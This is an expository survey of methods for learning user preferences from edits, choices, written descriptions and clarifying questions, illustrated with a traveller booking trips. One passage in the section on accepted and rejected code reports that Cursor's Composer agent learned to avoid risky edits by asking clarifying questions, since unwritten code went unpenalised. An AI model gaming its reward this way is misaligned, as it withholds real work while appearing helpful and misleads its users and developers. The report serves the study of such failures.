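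Another approach is to have a model describe the user's style in words. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) tests one such method, PROSE. Adding the writing samples to the description raised the model's score for following the writer's preferences from 1.15 to 1.46 on summaries and from 1.55 to 1.67 on emails, so the description had missed something the samples conveyed. But the description was about 14 times shorter, and a user can read and correct it.

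### Two readings of one edit

Participants in the DITTO study could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. Their examples were therefore partly edits, which contain more information than a finished text because they also show what the user changed.

Suppose the assistant offers the traveller trip A, which costs €400 and takes 14 hours. She replaces one connection, and the trip now costs €450, takes 11 hours and still arrives before 18:00. She has in effect compared two trips and shown part of her reason for preferring the second. Because she left the rest of the plan alone, the assistant can see that she accepted a higher price for a shorter trip, but not whether she also wanted to avoid a particular station.

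If the edit means only that the new trip is better than A, she was willing to pay €50 to save three hours, so r is below 6. If it means that the new trip is the best one available, she also turned down B, which costs €150 more and saves another two hours, so r is also above 1.33. The second reading gives a narrower range, but it is justified only if she knew about B. If the assistant had shown her only A, she may just have been improving A.

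Dutta and colleagues propose a formal version of this. If x is the candidate before the edit and x′ the candidate after it, the edit reveals something about

U(x′) − U(x),

the difference in utility. For the traveller this is −20 − (−22) = 2. They suggest that a system could learn directly from the change, x′ − x, if utility is *locally linear*, meaning that the same small change is worth about the same wherever it is made nearby. In the trip example, the change is half a unit of price (€50) and minus three hours, and it is worth 3 − 0.5r for any trip. The assistant could then look for other trips where €50 saves three hours.

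This assumption fails when there is a deadline. Moving an arrival from 16:00 to 17:00 makes no difference to the traveller, but moving it from 17:30 to 18:30 ruins the trip. Dutta and colleagues recognise that hard constraints, such as whether code runs, make learning from edits more difficult. Text adds another problem, because nobody can subtract one toast from another before deciding how to represent toasts as numbers.

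### PRELUDE and CIPHER

An assistant can avoid this arithmetic by asking a language model to explain the edit in words. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a framework for this called PRELUDE. An assistant writes a text, the user edits it, and the assistant tries to reduce the total amount of editing over time. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

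1. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar documents from the past.
2. It retrieves the preferences it inferred for those documents and merges them into one description.
3. The model writes a text that follows the description.
4. The user edits the text.
5. If the user changed a lot, the model infers a preference that would explain the edit, and the system stores it. If the user changed little or nothing, the system stores the description it had just used.

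Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 on 200 documents, using a second copy of GPT-4 to play the user. This simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and a tweet with emojis for scientific abstracts. The table shows how many tokens the user had to insert, delete or replace.

| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
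|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier edits | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar earlier edits, shown unexplained | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. Using a single description of preferences for every document made summaries worse than no learning, much as a rule learned from the traveller's holidays would suit her work trips badly. CIPHER's description was closest to the right preference for only slightly under half of the documents, while guessing would have achieved 20% for summaries and 25% for emails.

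Three people also edited a sample of the summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. However, Gao and colleagues told the editors which preference to apply, so the test doesn't show how well CIPHER learns people's own preferences.

### How people edit

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with simulated users and then with 30 people. Each person adapted ten summaries for children or for busy managers. The assistant either learned nothing, saw the last five edits, or kept a running list of inferred preferences.

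With simulated users, both ways of learning helped after one edit but brought no further improvement. Among real users, only the group with the running list made smaller changes at the end than at the start. This may not mean the assistant had learned, because all eight people in the group seemed to be deleting sentences and rewording almost nothing, which Gröner and Chiou suspect was due to fatigue. PRELUDE treats less editing as better performance, so a tired user can make an assistant look as if it has learned.

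The simulated users' edited summaries for children were also longer than people's, averaging 157 tokens rather than 88. When people shortened the assistant's text, it recorded only that the user "shortened the summary significantly", without any lengths, and its later summaries were no shorter.

People's ratings of a summary correlated only weakly (−0.32) with how much they then changed it. A small edit can fix a serious mistake, such as one wrong digit in the traveller's date, while a long edit may only turn paragraphs into bullet points. Gröner and Chiou also cite the objection that editing a draft steers people towards an acceptable result, which may be quite different from what they would have written from scratch.

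### Training on edited text

A developer with thousands of edits can use them for training. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that each edit supports three kinds of training. The developer can treat the edited text as a target to imitate, treat it as preferred to the draft, or use the amount of editing to score the draft, since a bad draft needs more changes.

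The difference matters when users fix only part of a text. Suppose the traveller changes the connection in trip A but leaves a hotel she dislikes, because she can sort that out later. Training on the edited plan as a target teaches the model to suggest that hotel, but training on a comparison between the original and edited plans doesn't, because the hotel is in both.

Misra and colleagues describe this with a number γ, the smallest chance that a user turns a draft directly into the ideal text. Under their assumptions, one round of edits leaves at most

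(1 − γ) × the original distance

between the texts and the ideal, where distance measures how much the probabilities of different texts differ. If γ is 0.8, at most a fifth of the distance remains. If γ is 0.1, as much as 90% may remain, and a model that imitates the edited texts copies their faults.

They tested this with simulated users who edited to satisfy either all or only some of their preferences. For summaries, the table shows how much editing the trained model's texts still needed, relative to their length.

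| How training used the edits | Users had fixed everything | Users had fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| As targets | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| As winners over the drafts | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| As both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation lost nearly all its benefit when users had fixed only part of the text, as the theory predicts. Using edits as comparisons held up better under partial editing, but it produced worse summaries than no training did when users had fixed everything. For emails, comparisons alone did best with both partial and full edits, so the table doesn't give a general ranking. Misra and colleagues didn't test the cost-based method.

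Edits by real professionals can draw on information the model didn't have, such as a recent test result. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical visits and estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one such edit. A model trained on the edited notes may learn to make up plausible test results.

Their remedy is to split each edit into *atomic edits*, the smallest changes that each serve a single intention. A language model classifies these, and the system reverses the ones it shouldn't learn from, then trains on the rest. Real clinical edits aren't public, so the researchers tested this on hospital summaries with simulated edits based on what clinicians had written. Training on all the edits brought the model's summaries closer to the clinicians' but also made it fabricate more information.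 Filtering kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the fabrications.

Jeong and colleagues also filter out personal preferences, such as bullet points or particular abbreviations, because other clinicians may not share them. An assistant for one clinician should keep them, since she would otherwise have to make the same edits in every note.

Kikuta's *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tested whether models could anticipate the changes that users asked for in real conversations, and found that some cases were inherently hard to predict. A prediction counted as a success if at least one of five suggestions was correct. Hiding suggestions that were unlikely to be right raised the success rate among those shown by 12 to 25 percentage points.

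### Accepted and rejected code

Programming tools collect reactions on a much larger scale. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that its completion model, Tab, handled over 400 million requests a day. Programmers can press a key to accept the code Tab suggests. Cursor uses acceptances and rejections for reinforcement learning and releases new versions of the model throughout the day.

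The model has to learn when to suggest something as well as what to suggest. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and staying silent earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 3p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* reports that Cursor's training used a threshold of this kind. According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

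What a tool learns from rejections also depends on how it defines them. The open-source system in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes any other edit. Someone who reads carefully for 11 seconds therefore counts as rejecting the suggestion, as does someone who types the same code herself. A programmer who presses Tab and then rewrites the whole line counts as accepting it.

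Checking whether users keep the code is more informative. According to daily.dev's summary of a 2026 post about Composer, Cursor's programming agent, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often after this kind of training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures are based on what users did after the first keypress, though the gains are small and the company measured them itself.

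Such rewards can still train the wrong behavior. Cursor found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. To a user, these questions would have looked like an eager effort to understand her. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

Academic work on code completion often leaves out the programmer's reaction to the suggested code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes methods that reward a model for resembling existing code, or build artificial comparisons from it, because an unfinished fragment often can't be run and tested. These methods treat the existing code as an example of what the programmer wanted, including any parts she meant to fix later.

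### When the user changes nothing

People edit only when the improvement is worth the effort. Suppose the traveller finds replacing a connection as much trouble as an extra hour and a half of travel, or 1.5 units of utility. She edits trip A because the new trip is better by 2 units. If the assistant had offered her trip B, the same new trip would have been better by only 1 unit, so she would have accepted B unchanged.

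An assistant that takes her acceptance of B as proof that B is best wrongly concludes that r is below 1.33. If it allows for the effort of editing, it concludes only that r is below 2.33. But allowing for effort makes her edit of A more informative. She must have gained more than 1.5 from that edit, so r is below 3, whereas ignoring effort shows only that r is below 6.

To draw either conclusion, the assistant must know how much trouble an edit is for her and that she knew about the other connection. If she didn't, the assistant can't infer her opinion of that connection from her accepting B. She may also have accepted B without reading it, or meant to change it later. Gröner and Chiou faced the same ambiguity when they excluded 16 people from their study who hadn't changed the first summary. They assumed these people weren't taking the task seriously, but some may have thought the summary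 was good enough.

CIPHER does the opposite and keeps its current description when the user makes few changes. Gao and colleagues had a good reason, because a model asked to explain a missing edit would infer that the user has no preferences. But if the traveller leaves a slightly stiff toast unedited because she is busy, CIPHER stores "formal tone" and may use it for the next toast. The description is in plain words, so she can delete it if the assistant lets her see it.

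## Does combining several forms of feedback work better than using one?

The traveller's choices between A, B and E place r between 1.67 and 2.5, but they can't reveal her deadline because all three trips meet it. If she writes only "arrive by 18:00", the assistant learns the deadline but very little about r. With both, it can book B and judge trips it hasn't seen. One form can supply information that another lacks, which is the main argument for combining them. The main risk is that misleading feedback in one form can distort what the assistant learned from another.

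### Multiplying the evidence

In the choice model of Jeon and colleagues, every piece of feedback has a likelihood, which is the probability that someone with a given utility function would have provided it. To combine several pieces, the assistant multiplies their likelihoods:

P(all the feedback, given r) = P(first piece, given r) × P(second piece, given r) × …

Each piece of feedback can have its own options and its own β, but they all concern the same latent utility, r. Feedback unrelated to r is equally likely at every value of r, so it doesn't change the estimate.

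Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 possible sets of weights for these three goals. A designer picks weights that work in two training settings, but many other sets fit equally well and produce very different movements in two new settings. The designer then improves one of the robot's movements and compares two others. After that, the remaining sets all produce the same movement in each of the four settings. The feedback contained no mistakes, so the example shows how forms can complement each other, but not how often they do.

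Multiplication also assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once her utilities are fixed. Suppose the traveller picks B over A and then gives B a thumbs-up because she has just chosen it. If r = 1 and r = 4 were equally likely before, the choice alone makes r = 1 about 20 times as likely as r = 4. Counting the thumbs-up as a second choice of the same kind raises this to about 400 times, although the thumbs-up adds no new information.

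### How reliable is each form?

People make more mistakes with some forms of feedback than with others, so β should differ between forms. Suppose the traveller carefully picks B over A and A over E, but last year, in a hurry, she booked a 20-hour trip for €250 when she could have had a 12-hour one for €450. If r = 2, that was a mistake, and it left her 4 units of utility worse off. The table shows what the assistant concludes if it starts with r = 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely and uses β = 1 for the comparisons.

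| Evidence | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two comparisons | 12% | 56% | 28% | 5% | B |
| Comparisons and old booking, with β = 1 for the booking | 0.4% | 15% | 48% | 36% | A |
| Comparisons and old booking, with β = 0.1 for the booking | 10% | 54% | 30% | 6% | B |

In the second row, the assistant has more evidence than in the first but makes a worse decision, because it gives a hurried booking as much weight as a careful choice. In the third row, it gives the booking little weight and still chooses B.

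Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using simulated people moving around a grid. Their system first estimated β from feedback about goals it already knew, then used that estimate to learn an unknown goal. When the simulated people made many mistakes, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1. It also helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen.

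Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing β too low rather than too high. If someone makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true utilities falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For the traveller's old booking, the likelihood of r = 2 is 40% at β = 0.1 but 1.8% at β = 1. They also claim that if someone makes no mistakes, no other utilities fit her feedback better than the true ones, whatever β the system assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim isn't true in general. The traveller is right to pick B over A when r = 2, yet r = 1 makes that choice more likely at any positive, finite β. In their simulations, guessing too low did little harm when the system learned from a single form of feedback, which supports their advice better than this proof does.

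Guessing β too low can matter more when the system also decides which form to ask for. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations very unreliable (β = 0.1). A system that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly. When both forms have the same β, comparisons are more informative at low values and demonstrations at high ones. Jeon and colleagues had found it best to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later, but their simulated people made no mistakes.

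Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and made comparisons that were easy to get right. Estimating β helped with demonstrations, made little difference with comparisons, and helped most when the system could choose between the two. To measure participants' mistakes, the researchers had to tell them which goal to pursue. A travel assistant could similarly measure the traveller's mistakes by asking her to choose trips for an imaginary colleague with a known r, but she might take more care then than when she books her own trip at midnight.

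### The choice of form as evidence

A user who has several ways to respond also reveals something by choosing one of them. Suppose the assistant is booking A, and the traveller can either stop the booking or replace a connection. If she stops the booking, the assistant can infer that replacing a connection probably wouldn't have made A good enough. It couldn't infer this if stopping were her only option.

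Jeon and colleagues call this decision a *meta-choice* and apply their choice formula to it:

P(form) ∝ exp(β₀ × average utility of the results she would get with that form).

β₀ measures how well a person chooses between forms of feedback. In the simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava, and a person could correct its route or switch it off. When every possible correction led through lava, the person usually switched it off. A robot that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. When a good correction was available and the person used it, the robot could infer that reaching the goal was worth the effort. Both inferences helped it act better in new settings, and the benefit grew with β₀. But when people chose the form at random, a robot that assumed they had chosen sensibly performed worse.

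Real users may choose between forms of feedback too randomly for this method, since Ellis and Huang's participants couldn't reliably tell whether their prompt or their choices would serve them better. An assistant shouldn't infer much from a user stopping it unless it knows the user was aware of the alternatives.

### Six forms in simulation

Metz and colleagues tested six forms of feedback on ten simulated control tasks. In six of the tasks, an agent had to make a body walk, run, hop or swim; one other task involved a robot arm and three involved driving. The researchers first trained expert agents using each task's true score. They then recorded agents at different stages of training, cut the recordings into segments of up to 50 steps, and generated feedback on the segments.

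| Form | How they simulated it | What the reward model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted segments into ten bands by true score | Predict the rating |
| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher true score, leaving out near ties | Score the winner higher |
| Demonstration | Recorded the best expert from a saved starting point | Score it above random behaviour |
| Correction | Paired a segment with a better one by an expert from the same starting point | Score the expert's segment higher |
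| Description | Grouped similar moments and gave each group its average true score | Predict that average |
| Descriptive preference | Compared the averages of two groups | Score the better group higher |

They generated 10,000 segments or groups per dataset, trained a reward model on each form of feedback, and used each reward model to train a new agent. In three tasks, some forms produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true score. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best in Swimmer. Other forms worked as well as or better than comparisons across the tasks, but comparisons still worked relatively well when there was less feedback.

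The success of descriptions is less impressive than it sounds because each simulated description gave the average true score of up to about 50 similar moments, as an exact number. That is much closer to stating part of the scoring formula than to saying "overnight buses are awful". Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

To simulate mistakes, Metz and colleagues added random noise to the scores behind the feedback and to the recorded movements in demonstrations. As the noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true score than those trained on descriptions. But moderate noise sometimes improved the final agents, especially those trained with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mainly reverses close comparisons, so the model learns mostly from the clear ones.

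A reward model's agreement with the true score was also a poor predictor of how well the resulting agent performed. In Humanoid, agents performed nearly as well as the experts despite relatively low agreement, while in Ant, agents did badly even though agreement was high. A developer who checks only how well a reward model predicts people's judgments could therefore choose the wrong model.

Metz and colleagues combined the forms by putting the six reward models' scores on a common scale and averaging them. A second version gave more weight to models that were less uncertain. The combination matched the best single form in HalfCheetah, but in Walker2d it did no better than the average of the single forms, and sometimes worse. In a preliminary experiment on an earlier version of HalfCheetah, every pair of forms without corrections did better than either form alone. Adding corrections, the worst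 single form in that experiment, tended to lower performance.

Irrelevant feedback leaves a product of likelihoods unchanged, but a plain average of scores gives every reward model equal weight, even one trained on irrelevant feedback. If only one of six models has learned the traveller's deadline, averaging cuts the penalty for a late arrival to a sixth, which may no longer be enough to rule out D. The mixed results may therefore be due as much to the averaging as to the forms of feedback themselves.

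### From simulated control to text and code

Metz and colleagues simulated all their feedback from the true score, or from experts trained on it, so the forms could disagree only because of noise or the experts' imperfections. People's feedback can conflict for other reasons, as Lai and colleagues found with stated preferences and choices, and Bansal and colleagues found with ratings and comparisons. A simulation with one true score can't show which form to believe in those cases.

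It also can't show whether different forms correct each other's mistakes. Random errors tend to cancel out when there is enough feedback. But if the traveller misremembers her appointment as being at seven, she will write the wrong deadline, choose trips that are too late and approve them. Her feedback will look consistent, so the assistant will be confident in the wrong deadline.

These experiments counted 10,000 demonstrations the same as 10,000 comparisons, although choosing between two toasts takes a minute or so and writing one may take an hour. Ghosal and colleagues also left out time and mental effort when their system decided what to ask for. Jeon and colleagues point out that both are easy to add to the calculation, but someone has to measure them first.

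Ou and colleagues found that combining ranking with rating did not make real users clearly more satisfied than pairwise choices did. But the PROSE experiments suggest that adding another form of feedback can help without creating more work if the user has already produced the material, such as old writing samples.

### HAI-Co², a worked design

Dutta and colleagues propose using several forms during one piece of work. Their framework, HAI-Co² (short for Human–AI Co-Construction), represents a solution at several levels of detail, so that people can give feedback at the level where it is easiest. In their example, a user wants a Python program that simulates a double pendulum. The levels are a written specification, a UML diagram (a standard drawing of a program's parts and how they depend on each other) and the program itself. The process works as follows:

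1. A language model writes two specifications. One has seven modules and the other has five.
2. The user picks the one with seven, deletes two modules and adds one for handling and logging errors.
3. A *preference decoder*, which is another prompted language model, turns these actions into written rules.
4. The system writes two new specifications that follow the rules, and the user picks one. This can continue until she is satisfied.
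5. The system generates four diagrams from the chosen specification. A language model compares them in a knockout tournament, using the specification and the rules, until two are left.
6. The system turns both finalists into programs. The user picks one and can comment on it, and her feedback goes into the next round.

This makes some feedback very easy to give. Deleting a module from a list takes a second, while removing it from a finished program could mean changing code in many places. Users who don't want to study a specification can skip the editing and wait for the programs. The tournament also saves them from reading four diagrams.

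The preference decoder is a weaker part of the design. Three of its five rules follow directly from the user's edits, since they record which modules she deleted or added. Another rule, that she prefers a detailed modular design, is inferred from her choice of the specification with seven modules. But she immediately cut it to six, and she may have chosen it for some other reason. This guess appears in the same list as the edits, with nothing like a β to mark it as less certain. The model that judges the tournament then applies the guess to diagrams the user never sees.

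The tournament can also eliminate the second-best diagram in the first round, even if the judge is perfect. With four diagrams and a random draw, the two best meet in that round a third of the time. The user, who is supposed to choose between the two finalists, then can't choose the second-best. Having the model compare all six pairs would avoid this with little extra computation.

HAI-Co² is a proposal, and Dutta and colleagues present the example as an illustration rather than a rigorous test. They used prompted copies of GPT-4 Turbo to imitate most of the parts and didn't build the learned utility function that the theory describes. They also asked 14 doctoral students in language processing to compare ready-made conversations, one with HAI-Co² and one with ordinary GPT-4 Turbo. Twelve thought HAI-Co² captured the user's initial preferences better, and 12 thought it was more suitable for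 writing software. Eleven preferred it on each of the other three questions, which covered adapting to changed preferences, making precise revisions and making complete revisions.

Both conversations used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the design. But the students only read the conversations, and nobody measured how much time or effort a user would need. It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from combining choices with edits and how much came from planning in stages, which might have helped even if the user had given all her feedback in words.

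### The same preference in two forms

A user who wants a security feature in her program can ask for it, or she can choose a version that has it over one that doesn't. Dutta and colleagues argue that the system should extract equivalent preferences from the request and the choice.

A user's choice between two programs can be weaker evidence of a preference than a sentence stating it. Suppose the programs differ only in whether they require a password. Before the user chooses, the assistant thinks it equally likely that a password is worth 2 units of utility to her and that she doesn't care. With β = 1, she would pick the protected program 88% of the time if she wants the password and 50% of the time if she doesn't care. If she picks it, the assistant's confidence that she wants the password rises from 50% to only 64%. After three independent choices like this, it would be 85%. If she instead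 writes "it must have a password", the assistant can be nearly certain that she wants one, and it also knows that this is a hard constraint. Real programs differ in many ways at once, which makes a single choice even weaker evidence.

A system should therefore store one preference for the password, along with a confidence level and the evidence for it. If it stores only "the user prefers password protection", it can't distinguish a requirement from a guess. If it stores her choice and her later request as separate preferences, it may count the password twice when it scores a new program.

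The forms can also contradict each other. Suppose she writes that the program should be as simple as possible but keeps choosing versions with a password. A language model that receives both has to favour one, and in Ellis and Huang's experiment Claude favoured the prompt more often than GPT-5.4 did. A user who switches models could get a different program from the same feedback without knowing why.

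The assistant could instead ask, "You chose the version with a password. Must the final program have one?" If she says yes, the assistant has a constraint it can check. It should also reconsider what else it inferred from her choice, because she may have picked that version for the password and disliked everything else about it.

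## Can the system help a user who does not yet know what they want?

A system can draw out a user's preferences by asking questions or showing options, which researchers call elicitation. For example, it might ask whether a program must have a password. Elicitation should suit people who struggle to write a complete prompt, because they only have to react. But the system has to choose its questions well, and some users have no answer until someone asks.

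### How to choose a question

The standard method considers every answer the user might give. For each one, the system works out what it would then believe and how uncertain it would still be. It asks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty:

reduction = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the system assigns all the probability to one value, and 2 when it splits the probability equally among four values.

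Suppose the assistant again considers r = 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely and assumes β = 1. It could ask the traveller "A or E?" or "B or E?".

| Her answer | Chance of that answer | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | Bits of uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, not E | 71% | 4% | 26% | 35% | 35% | 1.76 |
| E, not A | 29% | 75% | 23% | 2% | 0% | 0.90 |
| B, not E | 89% | 21% | 25% | 27% | 28% | 1.99 |
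| E, not B | 11% | 59% | 26% | 10% | 4% | 1.48 |

The first question removes 0.49 bits of uncertainty on average, because E costs €300 more than A and saves five hours, so her answer depends heavily on r. The second removes only 0.07 bits, because B is as fast as E and cheaper.

The question that reveals the most isn't always the most useful, as Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues recognise in their method. "A or B?" reveals slightly less about r than "A or E?", but it concerns the two trips that the assistant is deciding between tonight. One unit of utility is worth an hour of travel to her, so "A or B?" improves the expected booking by the equivalent of 0.79 hours and "A or E?" by 0.72. A question about her evening can help far more. Suppose the assistant knows that r is 2 for the traveller who has an appointment on 20% of her trips. Without asking, it should book B every time. If it asks, it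 can book D on the free evenings, which improves the average trip by the equivalent of 4.8 hours.

These gains have to be worth the effort of answering. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes recent work that weighs a question's expected gain against the mental effort it demands, and other work showing that the gain depends on when the answer arrives. For example, asking about the deadline is pointless once the assistant has bought a non-refundable ticket.

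The calculation also needs a list of possible questions and a model of what the answers would mean. If the model contains only price and hours, the assistant will never ask about the appointment.

### Questions written by a language model

A language model can come up with questions that nobody listed in advance. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, but did not have it calculate information gain. One version wrote examples for the user to judge, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third asked open-ended ones.

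The experiment had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each participant spent five minutes answering questions, labelling existing examples or writing a prompt. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases, and Li and colleagues measured the probability it gave to each participant's actual answer.

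GATE did better than participants' own prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons at the end of the session, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat prompts in all three subjects, although the difference for moral questions wasn't statistically significant. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding. These early results are encouraging but imprecise, because only 20 to 30 people tested each method in each subject.

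More recent work trains models to ask clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. That resembles the formula above, but it requires someone to know the correct answer during training, which is possible for factual questions but not for the traveller's r.

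### Do models ask, and does it help?

Without special training, models have tended to answer ambiguous questions without first asking what the user means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most of the models recognised well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time when answering them. The recognition rates are partly inflated, because the models often called clear questions ambiguous too. The study also used models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

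Newer models still don't ask much when they work on websites for a user. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 users of different ages and backgrounds, who each put a task into their own words. The nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 609 questions in 3,330 attempts. Only 24% of those questions concerned a requirement the user had left out.

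Forcing an agent to ask questions didn't help either. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met on the users' own requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%, probably because missing information wasn't the main problem. In 60% of the cases where a reworded request scored lower than the original, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. Only 17% of these cases lost points solely because the user hadn't mentioned a requirement.

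Agents also make different mistakes when asking for clarification. In *LHAW* (2026), a test on long tasks, a language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. The most common problem overall was poor-quality questions, mostly because agents packed several questions into one.

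Asking users more questions doesn't reliably produce better work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. It trained a model to ask relevant questions that a user could be expected to answer. This model matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

### When questions become a burden

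The number of questions is a crude measure of the burden on the user, because asking a customer to confirm her only order wastes her time, while asking whether she would accept a different product may be the only way to proceed. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each question one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and answer and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this score 75% of the time.

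When limited to one, two or three questions per task in customer service and shopping, eight models kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions and reduced the burden by 36–73%. Having the models check each question against the user's earlier answers cut the burden by another 13%, with little loss of reward. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking.

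These tests of agents used language models to simulate users who had the relevant details and gave them when asked. A real traveller may not know how much an hour is worth to her. She may also react to questions in ways that a simulation misses.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied those reactions in 180 people making everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions before answering. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, a user might say she wanted to install the lock herself, and be offered one that she could install but that would arrive a week too late.

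| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they also accepted more mistakes, most often in parts of the task that a question had covered. If the traveller's assistant asks whether she prefers trains or buses, she may be so pleased to get a train that she overlooks its arrival time.

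The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer, because the assistant used the replies to choose its recommendations. People may reasonably spend less time on an answer that suits them, but an assistant that has just asked about a preference should still show that its answer meets the limits the user stated.

### When the question creates the preference

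So far, we have assumed that the traveller has an r, which the assistant tries to discover. Psychologists have good evidence that people sometimes don't have one.

Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of winning €10 and another gives a 10% chance of winning €90, so both pay €9 on average. Someone choosing between them might take the first, because she will probably win. But if asked what each bet is worth, she might say €8 for the first and €12 for the second, because €90 is a large prize. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described this pattern in 1971, and psychologists call it a *preference reversal*.

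Each answer makes sense by itself, but no utility function fits both. If the second bet is worth €12 to her and the first only €8, she should choose the second. If she acted on all her answers, she could pay €12 for the second bet, swap it for the first and sell that for €8. The reversals in Ellis and Huang's experiment appeared when the probabilities changed, but here only the question changes. Random mistakes are a poor explanation, because they should produce reversals in both directions, and most reversals go in this one. A more plausible explanation is that a question about money draws attention to the prizes, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning.

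Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when they need one instead of recalling a value they already hold. The preference they construct depends partly on how the question is asked. Multi-criteria decision aiding starts from the same premise. Dutta and colleagues quote two researchers in the field who write that a decision maker's preferences "do not pre-exist" in her mind.

Losing information means something different when the user has no settled preference. Suppose the traveller picks B over A, which implies that r is below 2.5. The assistant then asks what she would pay to save an hour, and she says €25, which implies that r is 4 and A is the better trip. If she had a settled r all along, at least one answer was wrong, and a better question could recover the true value. If she didn't, there is no true value to recover, and the assistant has helped to decide which trip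 she takes by choosing how to ask.

It also makes elicitation methods harder to test. Ellis and Huang judged prompts and choices by how well they predicted later choices, which favored the earlier choices because they had the same form. The result might have been different if the final test had asked people to put a price on each lottery.

### Wishes that are settled but unspoken

Some unstated wishes are already formed. The traveller's appointment was in her calendar before she opened the assistant, so asking about it recovers a fact. Preferences of taste can also be fairly stable. Most people in Peng and colleagues' study of app screens stood by their earlier choices when they had to explain them. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, earlier choices helped to predict later ones, so something must have carried over between the two sets of questions. But the experiment averaged only 27 minutes,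 so it can't show whether those preferences would last until the next month.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart. One participant in the GATE study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant may always have been happy with university addresses and forgotten to mention them, or may never have considered them. Li and colleagues take such inconsistencies as a sign that users may not understand their own preferences clearly and completely.

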